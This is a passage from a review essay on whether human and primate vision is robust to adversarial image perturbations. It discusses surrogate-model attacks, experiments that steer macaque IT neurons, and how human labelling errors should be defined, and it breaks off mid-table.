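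They then ran five experiments of their own. In the first, they replaced the random wrong labels with labels that shared some visible feature with the picture. One pattern, an orange curve that the network had classified as a volcano, now came with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with the competing ones, where guessing gives 25%. They also generated new patterns resembling television static, on which people did no better than chance. In a final experiment, they selected 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks classified the same way. With competing labels, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance.

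The reply succeeds on the main point. Most of the agreement came from a minority of pictures, some of which plainly showed the object in question (one looked like a chain-link fence), and from educated guesses based on colour or curvature. But some agreement remains. Dujmović and colleagues chose tempting competing labels by eye, and people still did well above chance when the labels were random instead.

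Neither side's results measure human robustness. Most of the pictures were patterns made from scratch rather than small alterations of a photograph, so no perturbation budget applied. None of the pictures was made to fool people. Zhou and Firestone stress that none was created "with human vision in mind", whereas Elsayed and colleagues built a model of the retina into their attack. Dujmović and colleagues point out that some adversarial images fail to transfer from one network to another, and that nobody takes this to show that the two networks work in fundamentally different ways. Nobody concludes that the second network is robust, either, and a person's not being fooled by a pattern made for AlexNet is equally weak evidence of robustness.

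The 2018 draft suggests one reason for robustness that would hold against any attacker. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the altered panda, and thought the limits of the eye, or even of the monitor, might explain this, rather than how people recognise objects. An attacker who knew everything about the brain still could not use a change that never reached it. But this protects people only against the smallest changes. The 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues measured came from changes of 2 steps, so some changes within the crocodile limit do reach the brain.

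The newest experiment of this kind, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), used more realistic pictures and better networks. For each pair of four adversarially trained networks, the researchers searched for pictures on which the two confidently disagreed. One network might see a lion where the other saw a garbage truck. An image generator trained on photographs produced the candidates, so the results usually looked like something recognizable. Sixty people then each chose between the two labels for some of the 1,008 pictures. They largely agreed with one another. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Each network predicted people's answers 48.6–51.3% of the time on the pictures generated to make it disagree with another network.

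The second result is less damning because the two networks always gave opposite answers. Whichever label a person chose, exactly one network agreed with them, so the four figures had to average about 50%. A more informative comparison is with 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Even this comparison favours people somewhat, because the 17 networks were also adversarially trained and may share weaknesses with the four the search targeted.

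The search needed only the networks' outputs, not their gradients, so in principle it could also find pictures that people classify differently from one another. But it scored 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, or as many as 11,000 pictures in a run, and participants saw 203 pictures in a session. One run could therefore take more than 50 sessions, even if each person could report a precise probability for every label.

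### Illusions, camouflage and magic tricks

Attackers who have no model of vision can fool people. Some researchers cite visual illusions as a sign that human vision also has weaknesses. Borji (2022) replies in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that illusions take a lot of skill and effort to create, whereas an attacker can fool a network on many pictures with a single step along the gradient.

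Borji's comparison involves two attackers with very different tools. An attacker can fool a network in a single step only by computing its gradient, and nobody who draws an illusion has a gradient for human vision. Without the gradient, an attack on a network typically takes hundreds of queries. The effort an attack takes therefore depends on what the attacker knew as well as how robust the target was, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

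An artist also works more like a query-based attacker than someone with no access. Borji gives the example of the drawing that shows either a young woman or an old one. He describes how carefully the artist added the old woman's features without spoiling the young woman's, so that the old woman's eyebrow does not distort the young woman's ear. The artist could check every line by looking at it, and each look was a query to a human visual system. That visual system was a far better surrogate for the audience's than any network has been.

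A fairer comparison would attack people and networks with the same crude methods, and evidence of this kind gives Borji's conclusion some support. Random noise hurt the older networks much more than people, and the lines that Gilmer and colleagues drew across digits fooled a well-defended classifier but not people. So people seem to resist uninformed attackers better than many networks do. These results don't show whether people would keep this advantage against informed attackers.

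Borji also claims that human vision has given up a little accuracy over "a very tiny sliver of visual space" in exchange for immense robustness. We can't infer the size of that sliver from the known illusions, since they are only the ones people have managed to find. Wichmann and Geirhos similarly say that illusions are not general. The Necker cube, a wire-frame drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, depends on one particular arrangement of lines, and nobody knows how to turn an arbitrary photograph into something similar. Adversarial examples do differ in that they can be made from any photograph, but this is because attackers can use the network's gradient to make them. Someone attacking GoogLeNet by hand would probably also end up with a collection of particular tricks.

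Camouflage and mimicry evolve through a search that has no designer. A harmless hoverfly, for example, has the yellow and black bands of a wasp. Birds tend to eat the less convincing mimics, so the resemblance improves over many generations. In a threat model, each meeting with a bird is a query that returns one answer, and the search can continue for millions of years. It usually targets the vision of predators, not people, so a hoverfly that makes someone flinch is an attack that has transferred from birds to humans.

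Magicians also search for ways to fool people, by watching which tricks work on an audience. Much of their skill goes into controlling where people look, so spectators are often wrong about what happened to a coin rather than about what kind of object it is.

These successes are stronger evidence than the failure of network attacks to fool people, because a successful deception shows that a weakness exists. But none of the deceivers keeps to a perturbation budget. The magician arranges the whole scene, and the hoverfly's entire body is its disguise. Their success shows that people's resistance is limited in practice when an attacker has enough freedom. It doesn't show whether changing each value in a picture of bananas by 1% could ever make people see a crocodile.

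### What each attacker knew

None of these attackers had a full description of the visual system they were trying to fool.

| Evidence | Result for people | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote in Carlini and colleagues, citing Elsayed and colleagues | Alterations influenced answers after a brief look | Ten networks and a model of the retina |
| Crocodile conjecture (Wichmann and Geirhos) | No published test found | Does not apply; the argument rests on shape |
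| Random noise (Wichmann and Geirhos) | More accurate than older networks | Nothing; there was no attacker |
| Altered pictures in a scanner (Han and colleagues) | No significant loss of accuracy | One network, in full |
| Guessing machine labels (Zhou and Firestone; Dujmović and colleagues) | Above chance on some pictures, at chance on others | The networks, but not the viewers |
| Pictures that divide networks (Reznik and colleagues) | People mostly agreed with each other | The outputs of four networks |
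| Illusions (Borji) | Fooled by particular pictures | How the picture looked to the artist |
| Camouflage, mimicry and magic | Often fooled | Only which earlier attempts had worked |

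## Does measured human robustness shrink when attackers know more?

Researchers can't give an attacker a full description of a human visual system, but they can improve the surrogate model the attacker uses in its place and measure whether attacks succeed more often. The success rate should rise if earlier attacks on people failed partly because the surrogates were poor, and should change little if people are simply robust.

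Three experiments supply most of the human evidence.

| Experiment | Attacker's surrogate | Largest change to the picture | Viewing time | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten ordinary networks behind a model of the retina | 32 steps out of 255 per value (40 in one condition) | 63–71 ms | Which of two categories is this? |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | A group of networks | 2 to 16 steps per value | Unlimited | Which of two altered versions looks more like a cat? |
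| Gaziv and colleagues | One network, with or without adversarial training | Mostly up to 30 in straight-line distance | 200 ms | Which of nine categories is this? |

The results can't simply be ranked by surrogate quality, because the budget, the viewing time and the question changed with the surrogate. Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative because the researchers could change the surrogate and hold the rest fixed.

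### Ordinary networks and a brief look

People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze. A network receives the whole picture sharply, so an attack on it may depend on fine detail near the edges that someone looking at the middle couldn't see. Elsayed and colleagues therefore put a model of the retina in front of their networks. It blurs the picture increasingly towards the edges, at a rate based on measurements of macaque monkeys and the viewer's distance from the screen. The attacker computes gradients through this blur, so the attack can use only detail that the eye would transmit.

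In the main condition, the researchers altered a picture of a cat until the networks classified it as a dog, or the reverse. They did the same with spiders and snakes, and with broccoli and cabbage. Viewers briefly saw the picture, then ten random high-contrast patterns in quick succession, and pressed one of two buttons. As a control, the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it, which kept the same amount of clutter but broke its alignment with the picture.

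People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals or the controls. With cats and dogs, for example, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on the controls. But the effect was small. Veerabadran and colleagues report an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which people made errors 4 to 9 percentage points more often than on the controls.

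In another condition, neither answer was correct. Viewers might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". They chose the attacker's category more than half the time for all three pairs, so the alterations pushed people towards a particular answer rather than only making the pictures harder to read.

Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the retina model and the number of networks both mattered, but they did not test either on their participants. They illustrated the point with only one picture, of a cat that already looked rather like a dog. The cat looked less like a dog when they computed the alteration on fewer networks or without the retina model.

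They also say that the alterations did not fool people who had unlimited time. Their evidence is weak, since it is mainly their own inspection of the pictures and an email survey of 13 participants about a picture of a spider. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog test on 50 people without a time limit. The error rate was 13.5% on the altered pictures and 8.9% on the controls, but some of the difference may be because the alteration hid the parts of the animal that people needed to see.

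Elsayed and colleagues give two reasons why extra time might help. The brain has many feedback and sideways connections that their networks lacked, and these may make people fundamentally more robust when those connections have time to work. Alternatively, people with plenty of time may still be highly vulnerable, but to alterations that nobody can find using a network without such connections. Their experiment could not distinguish these possibilities, because every surrogate network in it lacked the connections.

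### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues did not need a time limit because participants could not answer their question from the picture's obvious content. For example, neither altered version of an omelette looks like a cat, even if networks classify one of them as a cat. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

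Yet the choices followed the alteration more often than chance in each of three experiments with nearly 400 people apiece, and the effect grew with the budget. One experiment used the same pair of pictures for two questions, such as which looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. The answers shifted with the question, so people were not just picking the more distorted picture.

At a budget of 2 steps, a network that wasn't used to compute the attack followed the alteration on 85.3% of trials, while people followed it on 52%. Both figures come from transfer attacks, so this comparison is fairer than one between people and a network under white-box attack. But the network was probably much more like the surrogates than a person is, so the gap reflects both people's robustness and how much they differ from the surrogates.

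Veerabadran and colleagues also compared two surrogates: a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small neighbouring patches, and a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. They trained both on the same data to almost the same accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%). The self-attention network relied slightly more on shape, as people do. Alterations made with the self-attention network swayed 52.5% of choices, against 51.5% for the convolutional network, a difference that could be due to chance.

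In a more sensitive test, people saw the two altered images side by side, at a budget of 16, and chose which looked more like the target category. They clearly preferred the one from the self-attention network. That network's alterations tended to follow the edges of objects, and the stronger this tendency, the more people preferred them. The better surrogate therefore relied more on shape, even though its design resembles the visual cortex less than a convolutional network's does. The improvement was modest, but the two surrogates also differed only modestly.

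### A surrogate that is itself hard to fool

Gaziv and colleagues' experiment made a much starker comparison. They used four versions of ResNet-50 as surrogates, one ordinary and three adversarially trained to withstand changes of 1, 3 or 10 in straight-line distance. Because the architecture and starting photographs were the same for all four, any difference in the effect on people came from how the surrogates had been trained.

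The straight-line distance, or ℓ2 norm, adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the square root:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\dots+\delta_{150528}^2}$$

Each of the 150,528 values lies between 0 and 1. Changing all of them by the same amount c gives a distance of c × √150,528, or about 388c. A budget of 30 thus allows a change of about 0.077 to every value, roughly 20 steps out of 255, or larger changes to a smaller part of the picture. Two different photographs in ImageNet are typically about 130 apart. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that random changes of up to 30 do not affect people's answers, so they concentrated on this range.

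The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 ms at the centre of gaze, followed by a blank screen. Participants then had unlimited time to choose one of nine labelled buttons (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect), whose positions changed on every trial. Some trials showed a blue circle or triangle instead. Anyone paying attention would get these right, so the researchers used them to estimate how often each person answered at random and corrected the results for it.

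In the first part of the experiment, the attacker aimed for any answer other than the original category. Alterations made using the ordinary network had very little effect on people, even at a budget of 30. With alterations of the same size made using the network trained at 3, about 90% of answers differed from the original category.

An experimenter who had only the ordinary network would have concluded that people withstand changes of this size. Obscurity, as Uesato and colleagues defined it, is the gap between the worst possible damage L and the damage L̂ that a particular attack does. With damage counted as the share of answers changed, people's obscurity to the ordinary attack satisfies

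$$L-\hat{L}_{\text{ordinary}}\;\ge\;\hat{L}_{\text{robust}}-\hat{L}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The right-hand side is large because the first term is about 0.9 and the second is small. So most of the stability people showed against the ordinary network's attacks came from obscurity, if a changed answer counts as a mistake even when the alteration is this large.

More adversarial training did not always make a better surrogate. The network trained at 1 affected people less than the one trained at 3. The network trained at 10 was similar to the one trained at 3 but changed fewer answers for a given budget.

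In the second part, the attacker chose a target category in advance. People picked that category about 60% of the time at a budget of 30, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Changes made using the ordinary network had no targeted effect. Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, limited to the same budget, and this did no better than leaving the picture unaltered. The attacker therefore needed both a large budget and knowledge of which changes would work.

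The attack did not depend on the particular starting photographs, either. It succeeded 51% of the time when the researchers started from pictures of the same animals from another source, 55% when they started from miscellaneous internet and social media pictures, and 70% when they started from random noise. They could also steer people towards animal categories that the network had no label for by aiming at the average of its internal responses to 60 example photographs.

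Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 ms made little difference to how often the attack disrupted people's answers. At 800 ms, people had more than ten times as long to look as those in Elsayed's experiment, yet the attack still changed their answers. Extra time therefore offers little protection against these alterations, whatever protection it gives against ones computed on ordinary networks.

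Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a sibling of the surrogate, a network with the same architecture and training but a different random starting point. Disrupting people as much as the sibling took an alteration about twice as large. The sibling was a much easier target for transfer than a person, because it was almost a copy of the surrogate. Figures like this twofold difference often support claims of human robustness, but it is unknown how much of the difference would remain if the attacker had an equally close copy of the viewer.

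The claim that better models produce stronger attacks is circular if the only reason to call the adversarially trained network a better model of human vision is that its attacks work on people. Gaziv and colleagues cite separate evidence that such networks respond to ordinary pictures more like the primate visual system does, though other researchers have found no such advantage. A cleaner test is to keep the type of surrogate the same and give it more data about the target.

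### Six days with a monkey's neurons

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, describe a test of this kind on a macaque. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the brain pathway that primates use to recognise objects. The attacker's goal was to change how strongly a site fires, without regard to what the monkey thought it saw. For a picture x and site i, the sensitivity is the largest change in the site's response r that any alteration within the budget can produce:

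$$s_i(x,\epsilon)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\lvert r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\rvert$$

The surrogate was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an extra layer that predicts the firing of the 21 sites. On the first day this layer was random, so the surrogate contained no information about the monkey. The researchers used the surrogate's gradient to compute changes to photographs that should make each site fire more or less. They showed the monkey the original and altered photographs for 100 ms each, in random order, over about five hours, and counted the electrical spikes at each site. They then retrained the whole surrogate on the recorded responses and repeated the process the next day with new photographs.

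They repeated this over six days. The surrogate had been trained on 20,000 samples by the second day and 100,000 by the sixth. Between those two days, the changes in firing at a budget of 1 grew by a factor of 2.7. The type of network stayed the same. The photographs were new each day, but the growth most likely came from the surrogate becoming a better copy of those 21 sites.

If Guo and colleagues had stopped after the second day, they would have reported that the neurons were much less sensitive to such changes than they are. This is a direct example of measured robustness shrinking as an attacker learns more. But it covers a few sites in one animal, and the last day's figure is only the highest sensitivity they could obtain.

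A budget of 1 is too small to turn a single pixel from black to white, which takes a change of √3, or about 1.73. When people compared an altered picture with its original, they correctly judged whether the two were identical 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a budget slightly above 2.5, the attack could make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally responds to its most preferred.

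The recorded sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the corresponding units of an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the usual belief that primates see more robustly. But they were slightly more sensitive than units of adversarially trained networks. Guo and colleagues attacked those units with full access, taking the best of 100 attempts from different starting points, but attacked the neurons only through a surrogate model. More knowledge of the monkey could therefore only increase the neurons' measured sensitivity.

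### Predicting a neuron and controlling it

Later work shows that attackers can target neural activity more precisely. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded the responses of about ten IT sites in each experiment to at least 10,000 photographs, shown twice each. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained network to these responses as a surrogate. The next day, they tried to raise the activity of chosen sites while leaving the others unchanged.

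Across three monkeys, the intended shift was typically 2.7σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a site's responses to ordinary photographs and 4σ covers roughly its whole usual range. Unintended changes were about two-fifths as large. The method worked about as well (2.9σ against 3.2σ) when the pictures followed one another quickly, as views do when the eyes move around a scene. The researchers had to compute a separate alteration for each picture because their model predicted that no fixed pattern would work on all of them.

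It isn't obvious what makes a surrogate good at this. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one to neurons in face-selective parts of macaque IT. The two networks predicted the neurons' responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to produce series of altered pictures that should raise or lower a neuron's firing in 11 even steps, and showed them to the same monkey the next day.

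The average correlation between intended and actual firing was 0.855 for the adversarially trained network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. The researchers also made pictures for which one network predicted strong firing and the other weak firing, and only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the actual firing. Wang (2025) reports similar findings in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* after extending the work to five macaques and ten networks. Two types of adversarially trained network consistently changed neurons' firing as intended, although most of the ten networks had similar accuracy on ordinary photographs.

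Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. Suppose a neuron's response depends only on a coarse feature of the picture, c, and not on a fine-grained one, f. Natural photographs vary a lot in c (a standard deviation of 10, say) but hardly at all in f (0.1). A researcher fits a surrogate and gets the weights slightly wrong:

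$$r=c,\qquad \hat{r}=c+3f$$

The mistake barely affects prediction, because 3f is usually about 0.3 while c is usually about 10. On ordinary photographs, the correlation between r and r̂ exceeds 0.999. But an attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient moves three times as far along f as along c. If the attacker moves a straight-line distance of 1, they expect r to rise by √10, or about 3.16, but it rises by only 0.32. An attacker with the right weights would have moved only along c and raised r by 1.

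A surrogate that predicts almost perfectly can therefore produce less than a third of the available effect. Wang and colleagues add that, in a larger evaluation by Prince's group, the networks that failed to control neurons tended to produce fine-grained patterns of this kind. Some of these networks could still predict which pictures from other networks would work. This suggests that they contained relevant information about the neurons, but their gradients pointed the attacker in poor directions.

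Models of the human brain have the same weakness. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tested networks fitted to brain scans of four people looking at photographs. Image changes too small to see could drastically alter the brain activity the networks predicted, while random noise of the same size did almost nothing. Changes computed on one ordinary network often failed to affect another, although both predicted the scans well. Adversarially trained networks were more stable, and changes computed on them transferred better.

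McNeal and Ratan Murty tested only models and did not scan anyone looking at the altered pictures. Still, their results make a failed attack on people hard to interpret, because an attacker might fit an ordinary network closely to a viewer's brain but mostly exploit that network's quirks.

### Fitting the surrogate to people

Very few researchers have fitted the attacker's surrogate model to biological data and then tested the attack on people. Veerabadran and colleagues report that in 2020 Yuan and colleagues trained a network to match face-selective neurons in macaque IT, then used it to alter pictures towards a chosen category. Both monkeys and people responded as predicted. However, Guo and colleagues report that the alterations were plainly visible, with Euclidean distances of 21 to 43.

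Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human*, went further by fitting surrogates to individual viewers. They used an image generator to make ambiguous handwritten digits, such as one that could be a 3 or a 7, and collected 116,715 usable answers from 246 people. Training on everyone's answers raised the surrogates' accuracy at predicting responses to these digits by about 20%, and further training on one person's answers added about 5% for that person.

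They then tested whether this knowledge helped an attacker. Eighteen new participants each classified about 500 digits, and the researchers fitted a surrogate to each person. For each pair of people, they generated digits that the two surrogates classified differently, for example as a 3 and a 7. If the surrogates were accurate, the two people should disagree in the predicted direction.

The share of digits on which the two people in a pair gave the two different intended answers rose by about 3% compared with the first round. Among those digits, the share on which each person gave their own intended answer, rather than the other person's, rose by about 12%. Both gains were statistically significant but small, and they came after a single round of fitting on a few hundred answers per person. The experiment shows that attackers can learn about individual viewers. Because the digits were ambiguous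 from the start, it doesn't show how small a change to an ordinary photograph could fool those viewers.

*MAME* (2025) tests the same viewer over many rounds. A server generates pictures with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the viewer responds to them in a web browser, and the server uses the answers to generate the next pictures. The experiment measures whether people can tell two pictures apart, so it doesn't test whether pictures can make them choose the wrong category. It does show that a query-based search with a person in the loop is practical.

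### Why every figure is a lower bound

As with networks, a better attack can raise the measured vulnerability of humans, so none of these experiments sets an upper bound on it. A failed attack doesn't lower it, so the adversarially trained ResNet-50's success still counts even though the ordinary ResNet-50 failed.

Gaziv and colleagues say that their figures are lower bounds, because their surrogates only approximate the biology. They give other reasons to expect better attacks, including that they used only one architecture. Surrogates trained to resist changes measured in the ℓ∞ norm also gave significantly weaker targeted attacks than those trained with the ℓ2 norm, and nobody has fully explored how the choice of training affects attacks. The researchers also don't know which alterations work on everyone and which only on particular people. The surrogate was not fitted to any participant,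 so the attack could exploit an individual's weaknesses only by luck.

In Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues' experiments on monkeys, the fitted surrogate overestimated the effect on real neurons. To find out why, the researchers simulated a monkey whose "neurons" were units from the same network that served as the surrogate, so the attacker had exactly the right architecture and only had to learn how the units related to the recordings. Even with as many training pictures as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unintended effects was a fifth of what the surrogate predicted. An attacker with a less suitable network and fewer pictures would presumably do worse.

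Guo and colleagues also chose a cautious way to estimate sensitivity. Neurons are noisy, so a site may fire 5 spikes more on one presentation of an altered picture and 5 fewer on the next, even if the alteration has no effect. Averaging the sizes of these differences would give 5, which would falsely suggest sensitivity. They instead counted a change as positive if it went in the direction that the previous day's surrogate had predicted, and as negative otherwise. Pure noise then averages to zero, but real effects also count as negative when the surrogate predicted the wrong direction, which lowers the estimate.

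The bound for large changes is already high. For changes of 2 steps per value, nothing here improves on the 52% from choices between two pictures. The crocodile conjecture therefore still stands, but only because no surrogate has yet refuted it.

### From a neuron to a mistake

The attacks on neurons are the clearest cases of knowledge making an attack stronger, but they don't show that the monkeys made mistakes. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot while pictures appeared, and didn't have to report what the pictures showed.

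A large change in a few neurons may also have little effect on perception. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues say IT has about 10 million neurons, and they tried to control about ten sites at a time. Suppose a later part of the brain averages 100 sites to decide whether a picture shows a dog. A shift of 2.7σ at one site moves the average by only 0.027σ. To change the decision, an attacker would have to move many sites together, which is a different goal and may need a larger alteration to the picture.

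Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues found that their alterations were nearly invisible despite strongly affecting neurons. They suggest that many states of IT may correspond to the same perception. If so, an attacker can push the neurons from one of these states to another without changing what the viewer sees.

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why primate vision seems robust even though its neurons are far more sensitive than expected. Object recognition in primates may not actually be robust, and nobody had attacked it well enough to notice. Alternatively, some unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later area that reads out the object's identity.

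The 90% that Gaziv and colleagues later measured in people favours the first explanation for large alterations. At a budget of 1, where people could hardly tell that a picture had changed, the second remains possible. But the attacks on neurons are weak evidence for error correction, because they were designed to change a neuron's firing, not to find alterations that would also survive the later stages.

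*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that model-guided electrical stimulation of high-level visual cortex changed monkeys' perceptual choices. But the stimulation was not limited by a perturbation budget, so this does not show that a small change to a picture could do the same.

Guo and colleagues propose deciding between their explanations by repeating their procedure with people's answers in place of neurons. The researchers would attack, record the answers, refit the surrogate and attack again. Their surrogate learned from 100,000 samples. Collecting that many answers from one person would take 1,000 sessions at the nine-category experiment's rate of 100 main trials per session. Wei and colleagues collected more than 100,000 answers by pooling 246 people, so the procedure is feasible for an attacker who targets the average viewer. Each answer would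 carry less information than a neural sample, though, because a person reports one category while the monkey's electrodes recorded 21 sites at once.

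## When people relabel an altered image, are they mistaken?

In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, about 90% of answers changed at a budget of 30, but a changed answer reveals a weakness only if the new answer is wrong. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until viewers say "frog". They are mistaken if the picture still shows a dog, and in that case earlier attacks had failed to expose a real weakness. But if the picture now shows a frog, the viewers are right, and their earlier robustness didn't depend on the obscurity of a weakness.

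### When people set the label

People supply the labels for most collections of test pictures. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) describes human perception as a proxy for an oracle, an imagined source of correct answers, but adds that people may also be open to attack. Its example is "the dress", a photograph of a blue and black dress that many people saw as white and gold. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* likewise treats human labels as perhaps the best available approximation to the truth, but not as its definition.

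The difference matters once people are the ones under attack. Let h(x) be the answer a person gives to picture x, and O(x) the correct answer. If we define O as h, then

$$h(x+\delta)=O(x+\delta)\quad\text{for every alteration }\delta$$

and the person never makes an error. Both L and L̂ in Uesato and colleagues' formula are then zero, and so is the obscurity. People would be perfectly robust, but so would someone who answered at random. Elsayed and colleagues reject this definition because it rules out adversarial examples for humans before anyone has looked for them. They compare the problem to asking whether a number is prime, where there is a correct answer and people in a hurry probably often miss it.

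*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) uses a milder version of the definition. The researchers attacked their own adversarially trained network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255, and the network misclassified 2,629 of them. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then tried to classify those pictures. The researchers counted a picture as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They called the other 727 "invalid". In 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, and the researchers concluded that the attack had produced a clear picture of the wrong thing.

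Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. This correction is sensible for comparing the network with people, but circular for measuring human robustness, because a picture is removed from the test when people fail on it. The 280 or so deceptive pictures could be faulty test items or successful attacks on people, and we can't tell which from people's answers alone. Even 90.46% is not a worst case for people, because the attack targeted the network and the estimate assumes that people would get all the other 7,371 pictures right.

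### Other standards of error

Experimenters usually score people's answers against the label of the original picture. *Adversarial images for the primate brain* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) explicitly adopts this standard, defining an adversarial image by how much it differs from an original that viewers classify without ambiguity. Elsayed and colleagues also score answers this way, as do Gaziv and colleagues. By this standard people can be wrong, and the 90% is an error rate. But the standard assumes that the alteration has not changed what the picture shows.

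Yuan and colleagues support the assumption by comparing distances. They altered photographs of human faces so that a model of a macaque's face-selective neurons would respond as if to monkey faces. At the highest of ten noise levels, the mean squared change was 100 on the 0–255 scale, or about 10 steps per value. Two unaltered faces in their collection differed by at least 2,500 (about 50 steps) and by 7,000 on average (about 84 steps). The alterations were therefore too small to amount to swapping one photograph for another, but a small change in the right place might still give a human face some of the features of a monkey.

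People looked at each picture for a full second and classified 24% of these altered human faces as monkeys, while they misclassified 3% of unaltered faces. The 24% figure is fairly rough because only four people saw each noise level. Two monkeys doing the same task were fooled more often, 56% and 46% of the time.

The researchers then spent a month rewarding one monkey for giving the starting label. Its error rate on new altered human faces fell from 48% to 10%, so the altered pictures must still have contained information about their starting category. The monkey may have learned to see the human face despite the alteration, or it may have learned what the alteration looks like and which answer earns a reward.

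Elsayed and colleagues also judge a hurried viewer's answer by what the same viewer would say with more time. Their alterations generally did not fool people with unlimited time, so they are confident that the images fooled the hurried viewers and that the true class had not changed. This standard treats an unhurried viewer as right by definition, so it can identify errors made at a glance but cannot test whether people see robustly in ordinary conditions.

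This standard also treats a stronger attack as less of a success. A viewer who sees a dog as a frog for a few seconds was fooled, but one who goes on seeing a frog has made no error. The supplement to Gaziv and colleagues' *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports that at a budget of 20 the effect was about as strong after 800 milliseconds as after 200. Nobody knows whether it would survive unlimited viewing, but if it did, this standard would count it in favour of human robustness. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who tries to fool people without a time limit will need a better source of truth than people's own labels.

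Researchers can also compare a viewer with other viewers. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) counted a picture's label as changed if at least 70% of people agreed on the same new label. By this standard, an individual can be wrong but a large majority can't. An attack fitted to a single viewer, as Wei and colleagues attempted, could therefore succeed, because most other people would disagree with that viewer. An attack that worked on nearly everyone would instead count as changing the picture's label.

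The 70% rule is hard to apply to Gaziv and colleagues' targeted attacks. People chose the attacker's category 60% of the time on average, which could mean that nearly everyone relabelled some pictures and hardly anyone relabelled others, or that viewers were split on most of them. The researchers guaranteed only two viewers per picture, which is too few to tell which of these happened. Reznik and colleagues generated their pictures without a starting photograph or a real object, so agreement among viewers is the only standard available. Ten people judged each picture. If they split evenly, as people may over a digit halfway between 3 and 7, there is no correct answer by that standard and nobody is mistaken.

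A photograph's label can be checked against the object that was photographed. For example, in *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2025) taught novices to identify moth species. A moth belongs to its species whatever people call it, so everyone who looks at the photograph could be wrong.

Talbot and colleagues also asked people to sort photographs into 16 kinds of animal. They used an adversarially trained network to make the photographs look more like the correct category, within straight-line distances of 10 and 20 from the originals. People named the animal correctly more often, and accuracy improved more with the larger limit. Three ordinary methods of image enhancement made larger changes (26, 43 and 106 on average) without improving accuracy. So alterations of roughly the size that Yuan and colleagues used can correct people's mistakes as well as cause them, and a measure that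 counts only changed answers would not distinguish corrections from new mistakes.

By this standard, the claim that people see robustly is empirical, because it could turn out to be false for everyone at once. But as Elsayed and colleagues point out, an altered photograph no longer records any actual scene. If the attacker replaced the whole photograph of the dog with one of a frog, it would be absurd to insist on "dog" because of what the camera originally recorded. Wichmann and Geirhos set their limit at 1% per value to exclude replacements like this.

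### How large is a budget of 30?

The crocodile conjecture limits the largest change to any value (the ℓ∞ norm), while the budget of 30 limits the straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm). To compare them, take a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with 150,528 values between 0 and 1. For any alteration δ to such a picture,

$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\;\le\;\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\;\le\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2,\qquad \sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$$

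The left-hand side is the root-mean-square change, a kind of average over all the values, so the largest change can't be smaller than it. The two are equal only when every value changes by the same amount. An attacker therefore gets the greatest ℓ2 distance within an ℓ∞ limit by changing every value by the full limit. A limit of 1% per value allows a distance of at most 0.01 × 388, or about 3.9.

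| Alteration | Root-mean-square change per value | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest budget in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments (2 steps) | at most 0.8% | at most 3.0 |
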